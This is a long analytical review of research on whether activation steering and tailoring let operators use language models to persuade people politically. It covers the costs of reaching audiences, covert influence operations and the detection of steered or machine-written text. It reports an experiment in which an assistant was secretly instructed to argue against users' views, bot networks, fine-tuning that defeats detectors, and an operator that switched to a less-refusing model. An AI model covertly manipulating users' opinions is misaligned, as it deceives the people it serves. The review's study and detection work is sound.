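Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, measured how steering changes other features of a text. They steered three models with eight to nine billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors for 11 behaviors. Most of these weren't political, but one was agreement with statements against LGBTQ rights. An AI judge scored the steered and unsteered answers on 15 features. The researchers had kept only features on which the judge agreed reasonably well with a human reader.

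Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the combinations of model and behavior, and more contradictory in 91%. They supported their claims with less evidence in 49% of the combinations and with more in 33%. Reasoning became shallower in Llama and Gemma but deeper in Qwen.

Kim and colleagues saw similar contradictions when their steered model endorsed same-sex marriage and then rejected it. Readers of such an argument may not know which side it is on. The loss of evidence matters because conversations with more claims tend to be more persuasive. If each claim really adds 0.3 points, a vector that removed five claims from a conversation would reduce its effect by 1.5 points.

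Steering alone would probably persuade less than a good prompt. This is an inference from separate experiments, and nobody has tested it. The persuasion studies counted claims in prompted text, and Adarsh and colleagues scored steered text without measuring its effect on readers' opinions.

Made-up quotations like those in Tam's steered text are a weaker reason to expect steering to fail. People in the persuasion experiments rarely noticed false claims, and those claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. A fake quotation may therefore persuade readers even if someone exposes it later.

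A second vector may also be able to repair steered text. Adarsh and colleagues added one to restore whichever feature had changed, and this worked in 78% of cases. In about 93% of the successful repairs, the model kept the behavior they had steered it toward. The method removed unwanted reasoning in 96% of cases but restored missing reasoning, which persuasion would need, in only 63%. The researchers read 484 of the successful repairs and found some other defect in about a quarter, most often repetition.

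An operator could also combine a vector with a prompt for evidence-heavy text. But the same prompt can specify which side to argue, so the vector might add little to the text's persuasiveness.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would have one open-weight model write arguments on a set of issues using a prompt alone, a steering vector alone, and both. They would keep the length the same, count the claims, and measure readers' opinions before and after reading. If the combination persuaded no better than the prompt alone, steering would give an operator another way to choose which side the model argues, but no additional influence over readers.

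If a host added a mild steering vector to an everyday assistant, the effect on users' opinions would be harder to test because it might be very small. Suppose the vector moved support for a policy from 50% to 51%. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change with a single yes-or-no question. Asking people before and after on a finer scale would reduce the number, but the experiment would still have to be among the largest in this field.

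## Whether tailoring arguments to each person helps

In the largest experiments, arguments tailored to each person were only slightly more persuasive than generic ones, or no more persuasive. Some smaller studies report bigger gains, but they often made a different comparison or measured something other than a change of opinion.

Tailoring can mean choosing a side for each audience, such as telling farmers that a carbon tax is too high and city voters that it is too low. This can be useful to the operator even if neither message is unusually persuasive. Tailoring can also mean adapting the style to a group, such as older, religious conservatives, or using personal data about one reader, such as their job, age and current opinions.

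Most of the evidence comes from experiments that tailored arguments to groups or to people's personal data. The researchers chose which side to argue, so the experiments don't show what a campaign would gain by arguing different sides to different people.

### What personal data adds

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried three kinds of personalization in their large British experiments on AI conversations. The simplest was to put the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it into the model's prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned models on conversations labeled with this information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. They also gave the same data to the reward model that chose among possible replies.

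On average, personalization added 0.43 points on the 100-point opinion scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. Prompting the model for facts and evidence added about five times as much without using any personal data.

The gain from personal data may be small partly because conversations already adapt to the person. Someone who objects to the cost of a policy gets an answer about cost, whether or not the model knows their age. But personal data also didn't clearly help single messages, which can't adapt this way.

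In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments for 8,587 Americans on one of four issues. Some people got a message based on one to nine facts about them, such as their occupation, religion and party. Others got a generic message, or one based on facts that were wrong for them. A control group read nothing.

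The generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. Only the difference between the generic and wrongly tailored messages was statistically significant. Using more facts didn't clearly help, and messages based on nine facts did about as well as messages based on one.

The issue mattered much more. The generic message moved opinion by 11.9 points on sanctions against China but by only 1.1 on renewable energy, which most people already supported.

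Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes about groups, which could put off people who don't fit them. They tested one model with one style of prompt. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with the two critics that their result doesn't rule out effective personalization by AI.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result in two American experiments with about 3,700 people in total. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view on immigration or on politics in the classroom. Tailored and generic messages changed opinions by similar amounts, roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about two points, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points, and their result is compatible with the small benefit in the British experiments.

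### Why some studies report larger gains

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence for personalization. In the study, 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4 in writing for ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent could see six facts about the participant, including education, employment and political affiliation.

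When GPT-4 had this personal data, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without it. Dalmiere and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of a "decisive role of personalization". But the comparison both replaces a human opponent with an AI and adds personal data, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of personalization.

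GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by about 22% over the human debaters. Dividing the odds ratio with personal data by the ratio without it (1.81 / 1.22) gives an estimated 49% increase in the odds from the data alone. The 95% interval runs from 3% lower odds to 128% higher, so the debates are consistent with either no benefit from personal data or a very large one.

The original paper reported that this difference was statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (2026) corrected a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion. GPT-4 held 150 debates with personal data and 150 without, too few for a precise comparison. Apparently nobody has repeated the experiment with a larger sample.

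Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographic facts. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies for *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* and found that political ads were more persuasive when matched to readers' personalities, though *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the effects on individuals as small. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports that pop-up warnings didn't remove the benefit, so a rule that only required platforms to label targeted ads might not protect readers much.

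Studies also measure success differently. Some measure how persuasive people say a message is, rather than whether it changed their minds. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), researchers varied a chatbot's personality or emotional language during conversations about charity. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed, but had no consistent effect on donations.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured both ratings and donations. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. People and GPT-4.5 then wrote short charity appeals, some generic and some tailored to each group. In two experiments with about 650 participants each, readers could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

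Tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones in one experiment. In the other, they raised an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both experiments used the same AI appeals, so better AI writing can't explain why tailoring raised donations in only one experiment. In that experiment, readers rated the AI's tailored and generic appeals about equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, and rated appeals written for the wrong group lower, at 4.55.

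Comparing well-matched messages with badly matched ones can make tailoring look more useful than it is, because part of the difference comes from bad matches making messages less persuasive. A campaign deciding whether to collect personal data needs to compare tailored messages with its best generic one.

### Combining steering vectors

To tailor text by steering, an operator would probably need several vectors at once, such as one each for the position, the tone and the reader's values. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested how well this works for style. They built difference-of-means vectors for 36 traits, such as a formal tone, sarcasm and rhyme, but none for political viewpoints, and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

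Traits that affect a whole text, such as formality, were among the easiest to steer, while traits that matter only in certain places, such as rhyme, were among the hardest. Political slant may be one of the easier traits because it also affects a whole text.

The researchers built and tuned the vectors on short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, then used them for writing emails and summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Addressing the reader as "you" was among the traits that carried over poorly in both models, which is a drawback for anyone writing personal appeals. An operator would have to test a vector again for each kind of text.

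Combining vectors caused further losses. With two at once, the average score for showing the traits fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and method. Most methods also made the text much less coherent, with coherence scores between 37 and 65 out of 100. The exception, scaling all the vectors to the same length and averaging them, kept coherence between 76 and 97 but still weakened the traits. With four vectors, most methods produced text that showed the traits barely or not at all.

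Averaging the vectors keeps the text readable but weakens the traits, partly because it reduces each vector's push. When four perpendicular vectors of equal length are averaged, each contributes a quarter of its usual push, and the average is half as long as any one of them. The operator can raise the steering strength to compensate, but then has to find a new balance between style and coherence.

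### When one value spills over into another

Vectors for different values can also overlap, so steering toward one strengthens the others. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions about climate change. They built vectors for factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to the future. An operator could use such vectors to give one reader an economic argument and another a moral one.

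Suppose the vectors for economics, d₁, and social justice, d₂, both have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.7. The Gram matrix G contains the dot products of these vectors, so its rows are (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1). The operator wants to move the activations one unit along d₁ and none along d₂, written w = (1, 0). Adding d₁ alone moves them one unit along d₁, but also 0.7 units along d₂.

Pan and colleagues correct this by multiplying w by the inverse of the Gram matrix:

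α = G⁻¹w ≈ (1.96, −1.37)

The operator therefore adds 1.96 times the economics vector and subtracts 1.37 times the social justice vector. The movement in each direction is now

economics: 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1

social justice: 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0

The correction needs no further training, but it makes the combined push about 1.4 times as long as d₁. An operator who shortens the push to its original length to keep the text coherent gets only about 0.7 units of economics. The more alike the vectors are, the longer the corrected push becomes. In the researchers' main model, which had three billion parameters, the similarity between social justice and obligations to the future was 0.87. Separating two vectors that similar makes the push about twice as long as d₁.

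The researchers contrasted each value with neutral text, so the four vectors share a large component, as the Kantian and utilitarian vectors did. Here the shared component made the answers more opinionated in general.

To test the correction, the researchers had an AI judge compare steered and unsteered answers and pick the one that emphasized a given value more. The net effect is how often the judge picked the steered answer for the intended value, minus how often it did so for the other three. This difference is zero when steering strengthens all four values equally.

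| Method (three-billion-parameter model) | Net effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vectors without correction | 5.9 |
| Vectors with correction | 14.0 |
| Prompt asking for the value | 16.9 |
| Prompt and corrected vectors together | 27.7 |

In one example, the model explained how to get a landlord to install insulation. Steering it toward accuracy changed its answer from stressing cost savings and property value to recommending inspecting the attic and measuring the insulation.

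Corrected steering did about as well as a prompt, and the difference between them could be chance. Using both worked best, so vectors may strengthen a tailored prompt. But the gains were smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the correction raised the net effect of the same kind of vector from 1.0 to 3.4 points. The study measured only which values the text emphasized, so it doesn't show that readers who hold those values would find it more persuasive.

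### Variety or more persuasion

Tailoring increases the variety of messages an operator can send more than it increases their effect on each reader. A model can write a different argument for every group, or argue opposite sides to different audiences, with little extra work. Prompting already makes this possible and avoids the problems of combining steering vectors.

Mistakes about readers could easily cancel the benefit of tailoring. Suppose correct tailoring adds 0.43 points, as in the British conversations, and wrong tailoring loses 3.1 points compared with a generic message, as in the American experiment. An operator would then do better with the generic message if more than about one profile in eight were wrong. The two figures come from different formats, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that guessing strangers' characteristics is a poor strategy.

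A company that hosts an assistant is better able to tailor arguments, because users tell the assistant about themselves. Even then, repeated contact may matter more than personal data. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI model about relationships every day for five days. The model used survey answers or a summary of earlier conversations for some participants and had no information about the others. Repeated use affected people's views of how competent, useful and close to them the AI was more than personalization did.

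The study didn't test political persuasion, and personalization did affect how people sought advice and what they shared about themselves. A host could use what users share to learn which issues they are still undecided about. Choosing those issues might be more persuasive than rewording the argument, because the effect of a generic message varied so much between issues.

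## Reaching people and what it costs

The persuasion experiments paid people to read a message or discuss politics with a model, so they provide little evidence about how hard it is to find an audience. When people aren't paid, getting their attention has usually been harder than producing the text.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the closest test of the host case, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant that ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

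For 1,422 people, the researchers added a hidden instruction to the system prompt directing the assistant to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The assistant was to do this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, then had one final conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

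The researchers chose basic income because it should have been an easy case. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or the effects of AI.

| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
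| Typical length of the passages on basic income (words per conversation) | 54 | 212 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The 95% interval for the effect of the hidden arguments ran from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations, so the effect was small at best. The one-point change in support for the monthly payment could be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew during the experiment.

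The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. In the earlier British experiments, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be about four times as large as the hidden arguments' effect. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect.

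### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject. After five weeks, only a third had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that without these changes, reaching the same share of people would have taken 11 more weeks.

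The assistant would have had even fewer openings on other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, the war in Iran in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 6% concerned politics and social issues more broadly.

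The rarity of the arguments only partly explains why the overall effect was small. Being in the treated group raised the chance of receiving at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations among the people the treatment reached, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

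A brief aside is probably too weak to persuade many people. Conversations with more factual claims tend to persuade more, and a two-sentence aside has room for very few. The effect may also fade within days. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, the treated group had moved by 0.099 standard deviations. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers chose the comparison afterward and who was included depended on what people chose to talk about.

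An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hidden persuasion works better when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid users to talk about social media and secretly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and after nine weeks it had almost disappeared. Users who raise a political topic themselves may therefore be a host's best opportunity, though they are often the most politically engaged and the hardest to persuade.

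### What a host could gain or lose

People noticed the slant even though the arguments were short and rare. The treated group agreed slightly more than users of the ordinary assistant that their assistant was biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (about 0.13). They were also slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the others, but more of them might have left if they hadn't been paid $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

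Even a small effect could matter in a very large service. If ten million people used such an assistant under the same conditions, a one-point shift would change the position of 100,000 of them. But the interval around that estimate is wide, from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain, so the true number could be several times larger, or the assistant could move people away from the intended position.

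Other features of the experiment make it hard to say what a determined host could achieve. It covered one issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and participants knew they might see persuasive material. Hosts would probably do worse on a more divisive issue. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and used only prompts, without training the models to persuade.

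The experiment also didn't test activation steering. A steering vector could change the tone and emphasis of every answer, including those with no opening to mention a policy. It would then affect many more conversations, but each would contain less argument than the two sentences that already had so little effect. As Velez and colleagues point out, a broad political slant would also give auditors more altered answers to find.

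### What it costs to start a conversation

An operator who doesn't already run an assistant that people use has to recruit users. The most detailed cost estimate comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In its first experiment, a chatbot tried to persuade paid survey participants to support lower, in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case was equally persuasive. In a second experiment, on three issues, a newer chatbot did no better than real campaign ads lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

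The researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Running the model (inference) cost about five cents per conversation. The cost per persuaded voter follows from these figures and the 5-point effect:

advertising per conversation = $199.74 / 55 ≈ $3.63

total per conversation = $3.63 + $0.05 = $3.68

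cost per persuaded voter = $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

If the model had cost nothing to run, the result would have been $3.63 / 0.05, or about $73, a saving of about 1%. Making a model twice as persuasive would halve the result. Nobody has shown that steering makes a model free to run or twice as persuasive.

Chen and colleagues compared this with two other ways of recruiting people, and with video ads that viewers can't skip.

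| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Unskippable YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Offering people a dollar made conversations cheaper because many more of them responded. The apparent advantage of chatbots over ads depends on how much the effects would shrink outside a survey. The researchers assumed that ads would keep only 1% of their effect and that chatbots would keep all of it. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any chatbot option.

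Someone who answers an ad and types a message is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start, so it is reasonable to expect chatbots to lose less of their effect than ads, though they would still lose some. Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than survey participants did. Even if ads keep only 1% of their effect, the chatbot in the first row has to keep about 74% of its own to match them. The estimate is based on only 55 conversations, and it counts someone who supports the tuition policy as a "persuaded voter" whether or not they change their vote.

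Recruiting enough people would be difficult at any price. The survey site had about 110,000 American users, enough to yield an estimated 5,500 persuaded voters. Showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000.

### How people judge AI outreach

Being open about using AI may also damage a campaign's reputation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Each person named a political issue they cared about, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them. Some were told they would talk to a human and others to an AI chatbot, and the campaign's stated aim was either to inform or to persuade. The table shows how much the AI versions changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

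| Judgment | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| It would have a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| I think less of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| I would take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

AI made people think less of the campaign, but the differences in willingness to take part could easily be chance. Average willingness was already below the middle of the scale. A campaign that counted only conversations would miss this drop in opinion. Saying that the aim was to persuade also made reactions worse, especially the perceived threat to freedom, which rose by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK.

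The participants were reacting to a description of a campaign, and their reactions were probably as negative as they would get, since the campaign always opposed their view on an issue that mattered to them. People may also dislike AI outreach in principle and still find its arguments convincing. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as either an AI or a human, and its persuasive effect didn't change.

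A covert operator would avoid this penalty for as long as readers didn't know that AI was involved.

### Posts in bulk

Operators can avoid paying for ads by posting on social media, where their text reaches people who didn't ask for it. Chen and colleagues suggest that flooding social media could be more cost-effective than chatbots, but they didn't test this.

*Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes a network of at least 686 automated accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times by September 2024. The accounts had few real followers, so they only replied to other people's posts, where anyone reading the thread might see the replies. The replies mostly supported Republican candidates, but some were about sports, which made the accounts look like ordinary users. A typical post got several dozen views. The network received 3,131 likes and 2,453 reposts in total,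 or about one like or repost for every 23 posts.

The text probably cost very little. At the rate Chen and colleagues paid for their chatbot's words, a 30-word reply would cost about 0.6 cents, and 130,000 replies about $750. Paying people $10 an hour to write them, at 30 replies an hour, would cost more than $43,000. Using a model therefore saves much more here than it does in conversations, where nearly all the money goes on recruitment. But an operator gets that saving from any model, with or without a steering vector.

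Nobody knows how many people such posts persuade, so the cost per persuaded person is very uncertain. If the network's posts averaged 40 views, they would have had about 5.2 million views in total. That average is plausible, since The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports 4.7 million views for 123,000 replies from a pro-Trump network on X, or about 38 each. If each view worked as well as a video ad does under the researchers' 1% assumption, the posts would persuade about 2,600 people, and the text would cost 30 cents per person. If a reply that people scroll past has a hundredth of that effect, the posts would persuade 26 people at $29 each. Neither figure includes the cost of staff or accounts.

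Keeping the accounts running may be the harder part. In 2026, X announced that it had found Chinese bots turning Americans against data centers. According to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts and found that their posts had no engagement, probably because X had suspended the accounts early.

Linvill and Warren compare the larger network's posts to yard signs, which make a candidate look popular without arguing for them. Such posts might have some effect even when their text persuades nobody. Still, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024), Linvill told reporters that AI posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year.

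### Campaigns that reached more people

CopyCop, the Russian network that runs its own versions of Llama 3, has been better at reaching people. Recorded Future reports that its targeted stories regularly attract many real readers and have sometimes entered mainstream political debate. These stories often come with deepfake videos, forged documents or interviews with fake whistleblowers, and pro-Russian influencers spread them.

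Most of CopyCop's AI-written articles are rewritten news stories that make its websites look like real local newspapers. When Recorded Future published its findings in September 2025, only six of 35 websites aimed at American readers had carried the network's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had only republished news. The AI text makes the fake stories look more credible, but the influencers bring most of the audience.

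A Russian operation in Latin America also relied heavily on people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported that the company had banned the operation's ChatGPT accounts. The operation ran a fake research center whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, these employees produced much of the center's published work themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

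The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation's impact as Category 5, which no operation it had previously disrupted had reached. Successes found only in the operators' own reports deserve some suspicion, since the operators had every reason to impress their superiors.

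The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports. It also produced social media comments in bulk. The articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, while the comments drew little attention, according to Antoniuk. The operators used the same AI tools for both, but did better with the articles, which ran in outlets that already had an audience.

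A fake institution doesn't guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described another operation, which promoted a supposed community of experts and reached relatively few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that the operations it covers all used AI-generated content but had very different results. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator quoted by LAist, said in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution.

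### Whether any campaign has used steering

None of these accounts describes activation steering. The Russian and Iranian operators who used ChatGPT could not have steered it. CopyCop could have steered its model, but mistakes in its published articles suggest it used ordinary prompts. One of them included a note from the model about being asked to rewrite a text, along with its knowledge cutoff date. The network on X switched from an OpenAI model to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse less, and its posts sometimes included parts of the model's instructions.

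CopyCop's operators wanted a model with a different viewpoint. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who Recorded Future believes runs the websites, complained in January 2025 that Western models were biased against Russia. A steering vector might have been one way to change that, but he instead asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune a model on.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses steering. Investigators learned how these models were set up largely from text that the operators failed to remove, and a steering vector leaves no such text. A steered model would still need a prompt telling it which article to rewrite or which post to answer, so leftover prompt text could reveal that a model was used, but not that it was steered. But operators have little reason to use steering, since prompts already give them one-sided text and a vector would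 not bring them more readers.

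## Detecting steered text

Apparently nobody has tested whether a detector can tell steered text from prompted text by the wording alone. This gap has limited practical importance, because platforms and regulators usually want to know other things about a suspicious post.

| Question | What answering it takes | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did a machine write it? | Enough text, and examples from likely models | Anyone, with errors; a host that marks its output |
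| Did someone steer the machine? | The steering vector, or the activations from when the model wrote the text | The operator or host, or an auditor with access to their system |
| Does it take a side? | The text | Any reader |
| Do the accounts posting it act together? | Timing, login and network records for many accounts | The platform |

Only the answer about steering depends on whether the operator used a vector or a prompt.

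### Whether a machine wrote it

Detectors work best on long texts from models whose output they were trained on. Political posts are short, and investigators often don't know which model wrote them.

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, mostly in discussions of news, politics and national affairs. They scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written post as more machine-like than a random human one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and all of them did worse on posts from the larger model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, than on posts from a small Gemma model.

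The researchers trained a detector on this kind of post, and it scored 0.97 overall, with 0.99 on posts of more than 150 characters and 0.92 on those under 50. But the best score any of their detectors achieved on posts by real AI-run Twitter accounts was 0.72.

Detection accuracy also depends on whether the operator has fine-tuned the model. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested detection on tweets that models wrote to take a given stance on one of 11 contentious topics, such as abortion or Brexit. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was 91% accurate on tweets from Llama 3 8B, but did no better than guessing after the researchers fine-tuned that model on ordinary tweets. People also did poorly, with 61% accuracy on tweets from GPT-4o and 54% on tweets from a fine-tuned version.

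Text from the unmodified models was easier to detect partly because of traits such as too many emojis and hashtags. A steering vector for political slant doesn't change the model's weights, so steered text may well keep these traits, and detectors may flag it about as often as prompted text from the same model. This is a guess, since neither study included steered text.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Dugan, McDougall and colleagues present a detector that works better on unfamiliar text and can also show what a decision was based on. They ran documents through the small open model Gemma 2 2B and used sparse autoencoders to split its activations into features. They kept the features that a short description could explain well, such as "the word 'thorough'", and fitted a weighted sum of them to separate human from machine text. The table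 compares this detector with a version of Gemma fine-tuned for the same job and with Binoculars, a detector that needs no training.

| Detector | AUC, familiar kinds of text | AUC, unfamiliar text | Machine text caught at 5% false alarms, unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 53% |
| Binoculars | 0.758 | 0.867 | 60% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.969 | 0.953 | 89% |

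The features are often very specific. One of the strongest responded to filler like "As an AI language model". In a separate test on academic peer reviews, the word "thorough" was a sign of a Llama model, although more than 9,000 human-written reviews also contained it. A 30-word post about immigration may contain few or no such clues, and Dugan and colleagues didn't test their detector on short political posts.

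### Watermarks

A watermark avoids the guesswork by putting a signal into the text as the model writes it. In the best-known design, a secret key divides the vocabulary at each step into a "green" list and the rest, and the software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Someone with the key can later count the green tokens and calculate

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, g is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose γ is one half and 130 of 200 tokens are green. Ordinary text would have about 100, so z is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. With the same proportion of green tokens in a 40-token post, z is only 1.9, and about one ordinary post in 35 would score as high. Short posts are a problem for watermarks as well.

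Whoever runs a model controls the software that picks its tokens and adds any watermark. A company can watermark everything its chatbot writes, but the developer of an open-weight model can't make the people who download it do the same, so the absence of a watermark is almost no evidence that a person wrote a suspicious post. Signed provenance records, which some companies attach to images and documents, also depend on cooperation, and they are lost when someone copies the words into a post.

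A company that steers its assistant's viewpoint could watermark every answer and still mislead its users. The watermark would show which service wrote an answer, but not whether the company had slanted it.

### Whether someone steered the machine

The closest test of detecting steering is *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026), which examined whether steering could serve as a watermark. Pletenev steered two small models, with one to two billion parameters, toward formality, positive sentiment, complexity or a random direction. Another model then reworded the texts, because a useful watermark has to survive rewording. Pletenev ran the reworded texts through the unsteered model and trained a probe on its activations to separate steered texts from unsteered ones.

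At the gentlest setting, the probe's AUC was between 0.51 and 0.65, depending on the model and direction. A simpler detector that used only length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary scored between 0.51 and 0.56. Both might have scored somewhat higher without the rewording.

Stronger steering was easier to detect, mostly because it changed the writing so much. When the added vector was 40% as long as the activations, detection in the Llama model reached 0.86 for the random direction, compared with 0.70 for formality and 0.59 for complexity. At that strength, the text had about twice the perplexity of normal text under the unsteered model. In the Qwen model, steering toward formality made the text more predictable, and detection also improved. The probe therefore seems to have detected any departure from the model's normal writing, whatever its direction or meaning.

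Instructing a model to argue for a viewpoint also changes how it writes. A detector trained to tell steered text from ordinary text might flag this prompted text just as often, so comparing steered text only with ordinary text can't show whether steering leaves a distinctive trace.

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) got much better results on an easier task. They steered each of two copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a different random vector, in which only 0.3% of the entries were nonzero. About 99% of the time, a classifier trained on examples from both copies correctly identified which one had written a new text. Without a trained classifier, comparing the text's activations with the two vectors identified the right copy 85% of the time.

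Several differences help explain the gap between the two studies. Ardoin and colleagues used texts of up to 512 tokens, while Pletenev's had at most 150. Ardoin's group also used a larger model, and their method did noticeably worse on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Most importantly, their classifier only had to choose between two known vectors. When the text came from a different model family, detection fell to chance.

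Steering can leave a signal that someone with the right information can recover. A host could use such a signal to mark its own output, and an investigator who obtained an operator's model and vector might be able to match them to published posts. With only the posts, the investigator wouldn't know which vector to look for.

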